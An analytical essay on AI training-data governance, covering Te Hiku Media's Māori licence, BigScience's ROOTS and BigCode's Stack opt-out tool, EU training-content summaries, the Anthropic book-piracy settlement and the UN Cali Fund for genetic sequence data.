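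Te Hiku's best protection is to keep the data and models under its own control and let others use them through a service, so it can cut off someone who breaks the terms without first winning a lawsuit. UK Biobank gained the same advantage by moving researchers onto its platform. In both cases, the protection depends on noticing misuse.

### Who speaks for the speakers

Te Hiku answers to five tribes in the Far North, but the recordings it gathered through its app came from around the country. Speakers from other regions chose to trust Te Hiku, but their own tribes may have had no say. Tribes (iwi) also contain smaller kin groups called hapū, which may want to make their own decisions. A brief from the research programme Tikanga in Technology examines whether a Māori data privacy framework is useful to hapū, using the case of Ngāti Tiipa, one of 33 iwi and hapū in the Waikato confederation.

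Uncertainty about who should give permission doesn't mean that no permission is needed. A company buying land with several possible owners would have to find out who could sell it. An AI developer could still use the uncertainty as an excuse to ask nobody, look for whichever body is most willing to agree, or settle for a national organisation because that is simpler. For biological data, Kukutai describes labels that communities can attach to a record to show where it came from and how they expect others to use it. One of these labels is for records in which several communities have rights. The labels have no legal force, but a developer could at least use them to find out whom to contact.

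Keegan proposes building separate models for separate groups, such as a Maniapoto language model and a Tūhoe one. Each group would then govern a model trained on its own speech, which would make it clearer who is responsible. However, the smallest groups might have too little data for a good model and would need to share, which would again raise the question of who decides.

### Open software and closed data

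The licence conflicts with open-source norms, under which anyone may use, change and share software for any purpose. Te Hiku has benefited from those norms. It built its first speech recognition model on an open design released by Mozilla, and Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, encourages other communities to embrace open software and hardware. A critic could fairly ask why Te Hiku should use other people's open work and refuse to share its own. Closed data also makes it harder for independent researchers to check Te Hiku's results and for Māori students to try out new ideas.

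Te Hiku argues in its licence that most indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open tools and data. If it published everything, the companies with the most computers and engineers could make the best use of it, while colonisation has left Māori less able to compete. Open release may still help some smaller languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, for example, has released a synthetic voice system covering several Catalan dialects. But Catalan has millions of speakers and support from a regional government, whereas only 4.3% of New Zealanders speak Māori fluently.

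The argument is stronger for recordings than for software, because a programmer who publishes code gives away her own work, while Te Hiku would be giving away the voices of elders, some of whom have died. It could publish more of its programming methods, and perhaps a small test set recorded by volunteers for that purpose, without releasing the archive. Te Hiku already shares some of its approach. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), it links to a practical guide to writing a similar licence and gives priority to requests from indigenous communities.

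## BigScience and BigCode as developers that accepted duties to data contributors

BigScience and BigCode, two open research projects that built language models from 2021 on, accepted duties to the people behind their data even though they worked largely with text and code that strangers had put online. That made them more like the developer that copied the nurse's interview than like Te Hiku, whose speakers chose to give it their recordings. Both projects documented in unusual detail what they did and where it fell short.

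### A plan with six roles

BigScience began in May 2021 as a one-year workshop. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, coordinated it, and more than a thousand researchers from 60 countries took part. They wanted to train a multilingual model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 on better documented data. They named the resulting model BLOOM.

Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, proposed a structure for holding the data. In public repositories, they argued, uploaders decide for themselves whether they may share a dataset, often without the legal help to know. Central archives are more orderly, but the people in the data usually can't see or challenge their decisions. The proposal divides the work among six kinds of participant:

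- **Rights holders** have privacy, copyright or other rights in the data, and decide whether to share it.
- **Providers**, such as publishers and archives, bring the data in.
- **Hosts** store the data, control access to it and deal with requests to remove it.
- **Modelers** train models on it.
- **A data stewardship organisation** gives the others a place to negotiate and supplies template contracts.
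- **Helpers**, including lawyers and advocacy groups, check that decisions respect people's rights.

Jernite and colleagues use the word "custodian" only in passing, at one point for Wikipedia's editors, but it best describes the host. In the nurse's case, she would be a rights holder, her university the provider, and the AI developer a modeler, while the host might be a national library. The university would sign a contract with the library, and the library's contract with the developer would include all the university's restrictions.

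If she then asked for her interview back, the library would delete its copy. The developer would already be barred from giving copies to anyone else. It might also have to fetch a fresh version of the dataset at fixed intervals, in which case it would lose the interview at the next update. Jernite and colleagues recognise that the scheme depends on this ban, because deletion achieves little if other people have copies.

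Providers could also use their own licences, and the proposal gives a Māori data sovereignty licence as an example. For providers without lawyers, it includes a draft contract with the host. Either side may end the contract by giving 60 days' notice and stating its reasons. The host must then stop using the data within 14 days and delete it, along with any processed versions. But the contract exempts existing "derived work", a term it defines broadly enough to include a trained model. The university could therefore have the interview removed from the library but not from the developer's current model.

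The draft has other weaknesses. It calls the provider's licence "irrevocable" and "perpetual" but includes terms for ending it. The governance group's values include "just rewards", a right to share in the benefits from one's data, yet the contract rules out fees on both sides. The nurse would not be a party to the contract. The host would have to honour her removal request, but if it refused, she would depend on the university or on whatever rights the law already gave her, much as UK Biobank's volunteers did.

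### What BigScience did for ROOTS

The model's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), distinguishes this long-term structure from the governance group's practical recommendations for BigScience's own data. That data became ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of 498 datasets in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that people chose the sources for 62% of the text. Volunteers held events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and built a catalogue of 252 sources. Each document in this part of the collection kept enough information to trace it to its source. The developer in the nurse's example lost that information when it stripped the header from her transcript.

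The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of crawled web pages. BigScience needed about a third more text to make good use of its computing time, and wanted to compare its model fairly with earlier ones that relied on crawled data. Laurençon and colleagues admit that this clashed with the project's values of consent and privacy. They call it "next to impossible" to identify the individual contributors to a crawl and ask for their consent.

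For the crawled pages, native speakers helped set filters for spam and pornography, and software removed email addresses, phone numbers, social media handles and similar identifiers. The software did not look for ordinary names, so it would have left in the name of the nurse's colleague. Volunteers could choose a source without getting its permission, and for hundreds of the websites they picked, BigScience took the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The code in ROOTS also departed from the plan because a bug made the software keep only files under the GPL, a licence that generally requires anyone who distributes a modified program to use the same terms.

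BigScience released a large part of ROOTS to people who committed to the project's ethical charter, and began working out release terms for each source. BLOOM was open to the public, so the project kept tighter control over the text than over the model trained on it, although a model can memorise some of its training text.

### The Stack and its lookup tool

In September 2022, Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow announced BigCode, a project to build models that write computer code. Its training set, The Stack, came from public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. The full download was 102 terabytes, and only the project's stewards could use it. They published a smaller selection, which was about 3 terabytes at first and 6.4 by December.

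*The Stack* (2022) explains that BigCode selected code with permissive licences, which place few limits on copying and changing it. These licences gave better evidence of consent than web crawling usually provides. But many programmers had chosen them before models could write code, so BigCode also let programmers withdraw their code.

BigCode's position on credit is somewhat unclear. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), the project's own account, reports that BigCode excluded licences with an attribution clause because it could not guarantee that a model would credit anyone. Yet it also says users of The Stack must obey attribution clauses where they apply, and even common permissive licences such as MIT require people to keep a copyright notice. BigCode did release a search tool that compares a model's output with the training data and names the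 likely source of any match. This can catch copied code, but it doesn't solve the wider tracing problem that archivists ran into.

In November 2022 BigCode launched "Am I in The Stack", a tool that let programmers check whether its dataset, The Stack, included their repositories. If it did, they could follow a link to request removal, which took two clicks if they were logged in to GitHub. Requests had to come from the matching GitHub account, so BigCode could verify them automatically. It kept a list of the requests so that the code would not return in later versions of the dataset.

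Anyone could preview The Stack, but to download it they had to accept terms of use. They agreed to respect the original licences, to replace their copy when BigCode released a new version, and to impose the same terms on anyone they shared it with. BigCode planned a new version every three months. If BigCode could no longer maintain the dataset, it intended to stop distributing the dataset in that form and restrict its uses further.

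### Forty-four people

Few programmers opted out. *SantaCoder* (2023), the paper on BigCode's first model, reports nine requests by 31 October 2022, four days after the dataset's release. They covered 299 repositories, of which the licence filter had already excluded 161. BigCode removed the other 138 from the next version of the dataset. By the time it prepared the data for StarCoder, a larger model released in May 2023, 44 people had opted out.

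BigCode also held interviews and workshops with 50 participants in all. Most felt neutral or positive about models training on their permissively licensed code, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. They liked knowing about the training and having a choice. But BigCode recruited them through research organisations and events about open data and the web, where people probably like sharing more than most programmers do.

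Some of those who opted out wanted BigCode to ask before using their code, or thought it unfair to use it without payment. Others worried about legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to them, about personal information in their files, or about their code being too bad to learn from.

The 44 requests are hard to interpret without knowing how many people had heard of the tool. If only one objector in a thousand had heard of it, they would correspond to about 44,000 objectors. Still, honouring the requests put little burden on the project. A developer that refuses to offer an opt-out because it would ruin the dataset would need other evidence, since BigCode's experience does not support that claim.

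### Personal information and old copies

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and email addresses in their code. To find them, BigCode paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to label personal information in 12,000 code samples, then trained a detection model on their labels. It used this model to mask names, email addresses, IP addresses, keys and passwords before training StarCoder.

The detection model had an F1 score of 90%. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged items that really are personal, with recall *R*, the share of personal items that the software finds:

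F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Software that found 90% of the passwords in a set of files would miss about 100 out of 1,000. That is a good rate for automated masking, but the owners of those 100 passwords would still be exposed. BigCode released the masked training data separately and gave researchers access to the labelled samples only case by case, because a file showing where the secrets are would be useful to a thief.

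People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, more than 1,100 downloads for each person who had opted out. Downloaders had promised to update their copies, but the published arrangements gave BigCode no way to check whether they did. Permissive licences also let anyone copy code into a new repository, and the owner's opt-out did not cover those copies. BigCode already had software for finding near-identical files that might have helped find them, but the people who had made the copies were entitled to have them.

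Released models were even harder to change. A programmer who opted out in June 2023 could expect BigCode to drop her code from the next version of The Stack, but BigCode had already trained StarCoder and published the weights. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that removing particular information from trained weights was an unsolved problem. The model's licence prohibits certain harmful uses and requires anyone who shares the model to impose the same restrictions.

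### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

BigCode had good reason to worry about old copies, because copies of earlier datasets had survived after the datasets were withdrawn. One of these, DukeMTMC, consisted of 2014 footage from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus, which researchers used without the consent of the people filmed. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) recount in *Data and its (dis)contents* that the dataset was taken down in June 2019 after the Financial Times and independent researchers drew attention to it.

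In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers to find out what became of three such collections: DukeMTMC and two sets of face photographs, MS-Celeb-1M and Labeled Faces in the Wild. Each paper cited at least one of the three. Critics had raised ethical concerns about all of them, and the creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M had withdrawn theirs. They traced problems to unclear licences, poor dataset management, and the new datasets and models that other people derived from the originals.

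Summarizing the study, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reports that the datasets were still widely available through file-sharing sites and derived versions, and that researchers used them hundreds of times in published papers months after they had supposedly been withdrawn. An earlier blog post, described in *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020), reports that more than 135 papers had used DukeMTMC since its withdrawal, 116 of which drew on derived datasets. Most of this use could therefore have continued even if every copy of the original had vanished.

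Counting papers probably understates how much a dataset is used, because companies often use data without publishing anything. Use may also decline over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, down from 21 in an earlier search. This drop doesn't show that withdrawing the dataset worked, because the two searches may have used different methods and newer datasets had become available.

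After publishing a dataset, a custodian therefore still needs to know who has copies and what they have built from them, and to tell them when data must be removed. A notice on the old download page reaches only people who return to it. BigCode's terms were a clear improvement because they covered shared copies and required updates. BigCode also promised to apply opt-outs to the labelled samples it had taken from The Stack. The hosts proposed by Jernite and colleagues would have had more control, because modelers could not have passed the data on.

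### What EU law requires developers to publish

BigScience and BigCode volunteered information about their data. The EU's AI Act now requires some of this information from anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

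The six-page template covers who made the model and what kinds of data went into it, with sections on public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data (text or images produced by other models). The last part covers how the developer respects limits on text and data mining and removes illegal content. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers that crawl the web must list the sites that supplied the most data. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, adds that the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

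The list would help a newspaper more than the nurse. Her university's oral history site might be too small to appear on it, and even if the site did appear, she would not know whether the developer had taken her interview. Programmers could use "Am I in The Stack" to check whether the dataset included their code.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Many large developers had released updated models since the template came out, though. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

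The search did find four summaries from smaller developers, and a similar document that Microsoft did not present as a summary. Blankvoort and colleagues scored all five on up to 242 points, giving important points more weight. They judged transparency by whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness by whether people could find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
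|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft answered one question about data sources by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Small organisations with far fewer lawyers earned high marks, which suggests that the form is not too difficult. But the grades measure how well a developer described its data, not how well it treated the people behind it. Bria scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template has few questions.

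Enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. The Commission can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Anyone may complain to the Commission's AI Office, so the nurse could report a missing summary even though she could not demand one herself.

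The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads the requests as a sign that the office expects developers to have their documentation ready. Mätzler's firm represents such developers and had found the office very cooperative until then. The office has modest resources, however. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported in October that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

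### Who does the work of opting out

BigCode made opting out about as easy as it can be, but a programmer still had to hear of The Stack, look herself up and act before the next training run. She would then have to do the same for every other developer's dataset. The opt-out form was for repository owners, so someone whose email address appeared in another person's repository had to come across it in the data and write to the project.

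An opt-out is easiest to defend where people have already given some permission. A permissive licence lets strangers reuse code for almost anything, so BigCode's tool gave people who had granted one a chance to change their minds. The nurse has granted no such licence, and the developer can't infer consent from her silence. EU copyright law nevertheless puts the burden of objecting on people in her position. It lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For online works, the reservation must be in a form that software can read.

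Asking permission first would respect contributors more, as some who left The Stack pointed out. It would also exclude everyone who never answered, and might leave a dataset drawn mostly from institutions with staff to handle requests. A developer could reasonably base the default on the evidence of consent, offering an opt-out for openly licensed code and asking first for oral histories. It could also do more of the work itself by contacting the people it can identify and applying each request to all its datasets. Developers could share a register of requests so people need to object only once.

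### Openness and recall

Open release made most of the scrutiny in this history possible. Birhane and colleagues could examine LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million images with captions, because its makers had published it. They found serious problems but warned that closing a dataset after such an audit is "often a step backwards". Closing it does little about the underlying faults, and companies' private collections may be worse. But open release also creates copies that nobody can reliably recall. Jernite and colleagues saw the same conflict in research, where scientists want a fixed dataset so they can repeat experiments, while people who ask for removal need it to change.

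Much of this conflict comes from treating inspection and copying as the same thing. A contributor can use a search tool to find out whether a developer has her work, without getting a copy of everyone else's. Outside researchers need more than that, but they could use a secure platform like the one that holds Foresight. They would then depend on the developer for access, which is a disadvantage when they are investigating that developer. An independent host like the one BigScience proposed would be better placed to decide who gets access.

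Commercial developers could offer a lookup without publishing their datasets. A lookup for web pages would need more care than one for code, because a search by name could expose people such as the nurse's colleague. A tool that accepted only long extracts and returned yes or no would let the nurse check for her interview by pasting in part of her transcript.

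## Paying for data through the Anthropic book settlement and the Cali Fund

Some of the programmers who left The Stack thought it unfair that BigCode had used their code without paying. Other data contributors have been promised money. The AI developer Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion because it took copies of books that authors and publishers owned. The Cali Fund, which the United Nations administers, asks companies that use genetic data to pay for conservation and for indigenous communities, and nobody has to prove ownership of the data. By October 2026, the Cali Fund had collected $7,085, and authors began receiving their money from Anthropic the following month.

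### The ruling on Anthropic's library

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, mainly Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company knew the copies were pirated. In 2024 Anthropic hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project, who asked a few large publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. The company then bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the scans and the pirated files in a central library and planned to store everything "forever", including books it had decided not to train on.

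The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on whether each of the company's uses of books was fair use.

Alsup held that training was fair use because it was highly "transformative", meaning that Anthropic used the books to make something different. The authors argued that they should be able to charge for training. Alsup compared the model to a person who reads widely and then writes, and thought it unthinkable to make that person pay each time she drew on a book she remembered. He accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised many books nearly word for word. But the authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Alsup said that the case would be different if it had.

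Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for the narrower reason that each digital copy replaced one paper copy and nothing suggested that Anthropic had shared the digital copies outside the company.

Anthropic argued that its downloads of pirated books should share the protection of the training because it had made them in order to train models. Alsup disagreed because the company had kept books it never intended to train on again. It had built a general library without paying, while other companies have to pay for theirs. He also observed that the library had no internal controls on who could open the books or what they could do with them, so Anthropic had failed to safeguard the books as well as to acquire them properly.

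The ruling places few duties on a developer that buys its copies. Alsup wrote that someone who purchases a textbook "owes no further accounting for keeping the copy", and the absence of that duty is almost exactly what distinguishes an owner from a custodian. When Anthropic buys a used novel, the novelist earns nothing from the sale and has no say in the training. Other courts need not follow one trial judge, but this is the clearest statement so far of which obligations lawful acquisition settles under the ownership view.

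### What the settlement covers

After the ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated copies. American law sets damages between $750 and $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. For the 482,460 works eventually covered, the total would have been between about $362 million and $72 billion. The two sides agreed on settlement terms in August 2025.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts the $1.5 billion fund at about $3,000 per work before costs. By April, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Anthropic gets no money back for unclaimed works.

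The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million in fees. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the judge cut this to about $101.6 million, and cites a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that the payment would be about $3,127 per claimed work after all costs. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher normally split the payment equally. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could therefore receive around $21 million.

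The first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported on 28 November that authors were receiving $2,203.56 per work. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists the original deadline for Anthropic's final $450 million instalment as September 2027. The company's stock market listing brought that deadline forward to within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Three outside law firms and a class member filed appeals in August, but the payments went ahead.

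Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies of them, but it keeps its models. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* mentions an exception for scanned copies, presumably those made from books the company bought.

In return, the owners of the listed works gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, including copying for training. They kept any claims over what Claude produces, such as a recited chapter of a listed novel, and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

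The $3,000 is better understood as payment for piracy than for training. Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use, and Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released models had trained on the LibGen or PiLiMi files. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) is therefore a little misleading when it describes the payments as following the use of pirated books to train Claude. An author should not expect a similar sum from a developer that buys her book.

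### Authors without a claim

To be on the list, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The number of works on the list is about 7% of the number of files Anthropic downloaded, although many of those files were duplicates. The class also excluded books that Anthropic had only from Books3, another pirate collection.

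Writers outside the United States often have no reason to register there, since copyright in most countries arises as soon as a work is written. Several Italian publishers were among the objectors. American writers can lose out through no fault of their own, because registration is often the publisher's job. Writer Beware quotes a writer whose publisher failed to register three of her books and will now take half the money for the two it did register.

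The judge overruled these objections because people whose books are not on the list keep all their claims. They do, but an excluded author would have to bring her own lawsuit. If she hadn't registered in time, she normally couldn't get the fixed damages under American law that made the settlement so large. She would have to prove what the copying had cost her, which might be little more than the price of one book. Owners of listed works were better placed to sue on their own. The 350 valid requests to leave the settlement covered 1,802 works, and about 100 authors and publishers who left have filed their own suits.

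The nurse would get nothing from a settlement like this one. Her interview has no ISBN, and she almost certainly never registered the copyright. Her university also put the transcript online for free, so the developer's crawler did not take it from a pirate site. The settlement pays people whose ownership is well documented, which is sensible in a lawsuit but doesn't reliably identify whose work went into a model.

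### Who should pay into the Cali Fund

The UN's Convention on Biological Diversity recognises countries' rights over their natural resources. A company that wants samples of a rare plant may have to agree terms with the country where it grows, including a share of any profits. But once a scientist has uploaded the plant's genetic sequence to a public database, any company can download it without contacting the country. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* describes the fund as part of an effort to close this loophole. The UN calls such data "digital sequence information", which is mainly the order of the chemical letters in DNA.

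Member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on the fund in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024 and launched it in February 2025. Their decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), says companies that benefit commercially from this data, directly or indirectly, should contribute. It lists the industries most likely to benefit, including drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding, biotechnology, and scientific services "including artificial intelligence". Companies in these industries owe nothing if they don't use the data, and public databases, universities, and public research bodies are exempt.

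That would clearly include a company that sells a protein-designing AI model trained on genetic sequences. It is less clear whether it would include the developer of a general chatbot whose crawler happened to pick up some sequences. At the convention's next conference, COP17, held in Yerevan in October 2026, the president's draft decision invited views on what "direct and indirect use" means.

The suggested contribution is 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue. It applies to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. For a company with $200 million in revenue and $30 million in profit, the contribution would be $300,000 based on profit or $200,000 based on revenue. The decision doesn't specify which measure applies, so the company would presumably choose the lower amount.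 The table compares this company with two less profitable companies of the same size.

| Revenue | Profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $30 million | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| $200 million | $10 million | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $200 million | Loss | $0 | $200,000 |

The two measures produce the same payment when profit is 10% of revenue. Below that, the company pays less under the profit measure, and could pay nothing if it makes a loss. AI developers can have large revenues and still lose money for years. A loss is a reasonable excuse for not paying if the fund is meant to return a share of what companies earn from the data, but revenue is the better measure if the fund is meant to charge them for using it.

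Both rates apply to the whole company, however much data it uses. No one has to trace a product back to particular sequences, but a drug company with one product based on them could pay a percentage of its income from all the others. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, found documents in which an international federation of drug manufacturers called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

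COP17 was supposed to settle the rates. The president's draft, also titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, instead reaffirmed them as indicative, referred a study of them to another committee, and proposed exploring charges based on particular products and services. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts. The next conference is in 2028.

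### Half for indigenous peoples and local communities

Under the 2024 decision, at least half of the Cali Fund's money should support needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify, "where appropriate" and subject to national law. The fund can pay this share through governments or directly to institutions that the communities choose. Most of the rest is for conservation and scientific capacity in developing countries.

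The draft for COP17 included a temporary formula for dividing the money. Half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, mostly in developing countries, with a tenth of that half reserved for those in rich countries, such as Māori. The other half would go to governments of developing countries and of countries moving to market economies. They would share 20% of it equally, 10% according to national income, and 70% according to an index of each country's biodiversity. The fund could pay out under this formula only after raising $150 million. At that point, $75 million would be for indigenous peoples and local communities, including $7.5 million for those in rich countries.

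The fund is far short of its $150 million target. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that it had collected $7,085 by 20 October. The money came from three companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). The profitable company in the example would owe $200,000, or 28 times that total. It would take 750 such companies to reach the target in a year.

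The first payment to the Cali Fund came from an AI start-up that uses public sequence data. TierraViva AI (2025) sent $1,000 in November 2025, although the company was too small to be expected to contribute. Devex's *The problem with zombie funds* notes that Paul Oldham, who runs the company, had worked on the early research behind the fund, so his payment is weak evidence of what other companies will do.

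Basecamp Research, a London company that trains AI models on genetic sequences, deals with source countries more directly. It collects samples under agreements that promise royalties to the places the samples come from. This works because the company knows where it collected each sample. Somebody who downloads sequences from a public database may not know their origin, since records of geographical origin are often incomplete, according to the 2024 decision.

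### Why the money has not come in

The Cali Fund's *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026) describes the fund as the first of its kind to rely mainly on private companies. Contributing is voluntary, and few countries have given companies a reason to do it. A company that pays $200,000 can download the same sequences as a rival that pays nothing. Anthropic, by contrast, was facing a trial when it settled.

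The main incentive for companies to contribute is an annual certificate. A company that pays at the suggested rate is supposed to receive one, and should then not be expected to share more money that year for data the scheme covers. Companies might value this protection, but countries have not settled its legal effect. The COP17 draft included a request for countries to identify what they would need to change in national law to recognise the certificates. Until countries recognise them, a company could pay the fund and still face a separate demand from a country with its own rules.

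Governments also disagree about how the fund should operate. Carbon Pulse's *LCAW26* (2026) reports that eight countries and the EU called in June for closer cooperation with business to bring in contributions. Third World Network (2026) reports that in August, African countries and a group of especially biodiverse countries asked to review the agreements under which UN bodies run the fund. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on* points to a gap in who pays, because public institutions also use the data and license the resulting patents to industry.

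### Whether contributors deserve a share

The fairness argument is that a developer who has gained something valuable from other people's work should return part of it. The facts in Bartz support this. Alsup found that Anthropic especially valued well-written books because customers wanted Claude to write well. Anthropic could have trained Claude without them, but it would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. The authors' work therefore saved it money, though nobody knows how much.

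Alsup's comparison with a human reader is the best reply. A novelist learns from hundreds of other novelists and owes them nothing beyond the price of their books, if that. Copyright would be intolerable if she owed them more. But the comparison is more persuasive about copyright than about fairness. Most novelists both borrow from others and are borrowed from, while a developer takes from all of them and sells a product that can help other people compete with them. Alsup accepted that Claude could do this, but he didn't think it made the training unlawful.

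Developers can also argue that contributors already benefit because anyone can use a free chatbot. The Cali decision counts training, technology and shared knowledge as benefits, but describes them as complementary to money. A free chatbot is also a weak example of benefit sharing because the nurse gets the same thing as someone who contributed nothing.

### The value of a single record

A more practical objection to paying a novelist for a single book is that one record is worth almost nothing to a large model.

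This reasoning underestimates what contributors supply together. Suppose the value of a collection grows with the logarithm of the number of books, so that each doubling adds the same amount. A collection of *n* books is then worth *k* ln *n*, where *k* is a constant that converts the logarithm into money. If the collection has ten million equally useful books, removing any one of them lowers its value by about *k*/*n*. If the developer paid authors that much per book, the payments would total *n* × *k*/*n*, or *k*. The whole collection is worth *k* ln 10,000,000, or about 16*k*, so the authors would share roughly a sixteenth of the value they had jointly supplied.

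The logarithm is only an assumption, but a similar gap appears whenever each extra book adds less than the one before. Each author is dispensable because the others are there. The authors aren't necessarily owed the other fifteen-sixteenths, since the collection would be worth nothing to Anthropic without its engineers and computers, but the tiny value of each record is a poor reason to pay the group nothing.

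### The cost of paying people

Small payments may still not be worth sending. The court expected the Anthropic settlement's administrator to cost about $15 million, or roughly $34 for each claimed work. That is reasonable when a work earns around $3,000, but it would far exceed the payment for a web page that earned ten cents.

The administrator also had unusually good records. It used ISBN databases, the Copyright Office, and information from the Authors Guild and more than 170 publishers, and its notices apparently reached someone connected with 99.5% of the works. Even so, the novelist Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the opt-out deadline, and the judge let her opt out late. Web pages have no comparable databases, and many of their authors are anonymous.

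Paying per document could also have bad effects. If developers paid ten cents for every page they trained on, people would use AI to produce millions of pages, and the money would go to whoever published the most.

Collective payment avoids most of these problems. The Cali Fund can pay out without anyone tracing which sequence helped a company or who first collected the plant. A similar fund for training data could take a percentage of developers' revenue, much like the royalties proposed for a public data trust, and spend it on libraries, local newspapers or oral history projects. The nurse might never be paid, but her university could afford to record more interviews.

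The drawback is that someone has to decide who counts as the community and what it needs. Under the COP17 formula, a country with rich biodiversity could receive a large share even if companies had used few sequences from its species. Governments may handle some of the money meant for communities, including communities they have treated badly. People who disagree with how the money is spent can't withdraw their share. These drawbacks seem acceptable for text from the open web, because the realistic alternative is paying nobody. For a few thousand identifiable books, or the recordings of one iwi, paying the people concerned is better.

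Collective payment also needs a way to make companies pay. The Cali Fund has a workable method of distributing money but almost none to distribute. A compulsory levy would fix this, but countries would have to agree on one or risk driving companies to places without it.

### Whether paying is enough

Suppose a jeweller secretly rents out a ring that a customer has left for repair, then offers her half the fee. Even if she is glad of the money, the jeweller has broken their arrangement. The strict rule against unauthorised profit applies similarly to trustees. So for a custodian, it matters a good deal whether the contributor could have refused.

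The authors in Bartz learned what Anthropic had done long afterward, and the settlement compensated them but gave them no say in future training. Several objectors wanted more, such as a licensing scheme, credit to sources in Claude's answers, or deletion of the models. The judge replied that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic can still buy the same books, scan them and train on them, at least under Alsup's ruling.

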